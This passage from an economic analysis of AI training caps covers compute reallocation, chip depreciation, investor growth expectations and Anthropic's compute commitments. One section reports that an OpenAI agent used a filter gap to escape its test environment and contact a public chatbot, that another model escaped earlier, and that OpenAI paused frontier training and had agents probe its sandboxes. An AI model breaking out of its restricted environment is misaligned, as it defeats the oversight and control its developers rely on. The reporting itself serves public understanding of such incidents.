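Moving chips to inference could lower prices for everyone if many developers did it at once. A cap alone would probably not cause a glut. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Stopping its final training runs would therefore have freed less than 2 percent of the world's supply. A release ban that led every leading developer to give up most of its research would free far more.

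The boundary between training and inference is also becoming less clear. Muppidi reported that Peter Hoeschele, who runs OpenAI's Stargate data center team, said its models should ideally be running, training and improving all the time. A model that learns from its own answers must first generate them, which looks like inference. A cap that counted all of that work as training would cost far more than the table shows, but developers could get around a cap that counted none of it.

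The age of the campus affects the loss almost as much as the type of restraint does. A halt three years after opening destroys $14.5 billion less than a halt on the first day, because the chips have already lost much of their value. But operators keep buying new chips, which raises the potential loss again. A government that expected to need a halt could reduce the loss by first restricting replacements and letting the existing chips age.

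### OpenAI's eleven-day pause

OpenAI has shown that a developer can stop its most advanced training without closing a data center. On September 20, 2026, one of its agents used a gap in the filters around its test environment to contact a public chatbot. The Chinese newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models but kept ChatGPT and its service for software developers running. This was OpenAI's second such pause in about a month. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had halted frontier training in August and shifted resources to safety after another model escaped.

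During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. They found previously unknown flaws, the company fixed them, and training resumed on October 1 (Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)). OpenAI also decided to begin a new training run rather than restart the one involved in the incident. It therefore gave up at least some of the computing it had already used on that run, which someone influenced by sunk costs would have been reluctant to do.

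OpenAI had other work for its chips. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that nine days before the incident, the company was turning away new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because it lacked capacity. Even leaving the chips idle would not have been ruinous, since at Epoch AI's annual cost, a full gigawatt unused for 11 days costs about $256 million.

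But such a short pause is weak evidence about a lasting limit. OpenAI chose to stop and everyone expected it to start again, so landlords and lenders had no reason to reconsider their contracts. Nobody had to find a new tenant or cancel an order for chips. A cap that lasted for years would test whether inference could keep the chips busy long after the existing models had stopped improving.

### What investors thought they were buying

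If investors were counting on better models, as Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects, restraint could reduce a data center's value even if every chip stayed in use. Suppose they expect a campus to earn $8 billion in its first year and 20 percent more each year as better models attract more customers. Over six years, it would earn about $79 billion. If a cap held its earnings at $8 billion a year, it would earn $48 billion, about 40 percent less, for the same amount of computing.

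Anthropic's ability to pay for its computing commitments depends heavily on growth. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts those commitments at $542 billion to $567 billion, while *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts them at roughly $800 billion. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level of $16.8 billion per quarter, Anthropic would need eight to twelve years of revenue to cover them. Computing already took 58 percent of revenue that quarter, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026).

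Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to use AI to build better AI, and a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A training cap would rule out much of that plan. It could also hurt suppliers, since Broadcom, which helps make Anthropic's chips, has promised to support the $63 billion purchase.

This is a strong objection to the $2.8 billion estimate, which treats the campus as worth what it cost and ignores the growth its owners hoped for. But a cap that applied to every developer would also remove the threat that rivals would release better models. Anthropic could then sell its existing models for longer and use its research chips to serve more than three times as many customers, if it could find them. Companies are still finding new uses for existing models, so revenue might grow for several years without larger training runs.

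Investors' losses from a cap would also depend on whether they had expected one. Investors who thought a cap likely would have paid less for the campus and lent less against it. A government can therefore reduce these losses by announcing early which kinds of training it may restrict, although the warning might also discourage some companies from building.
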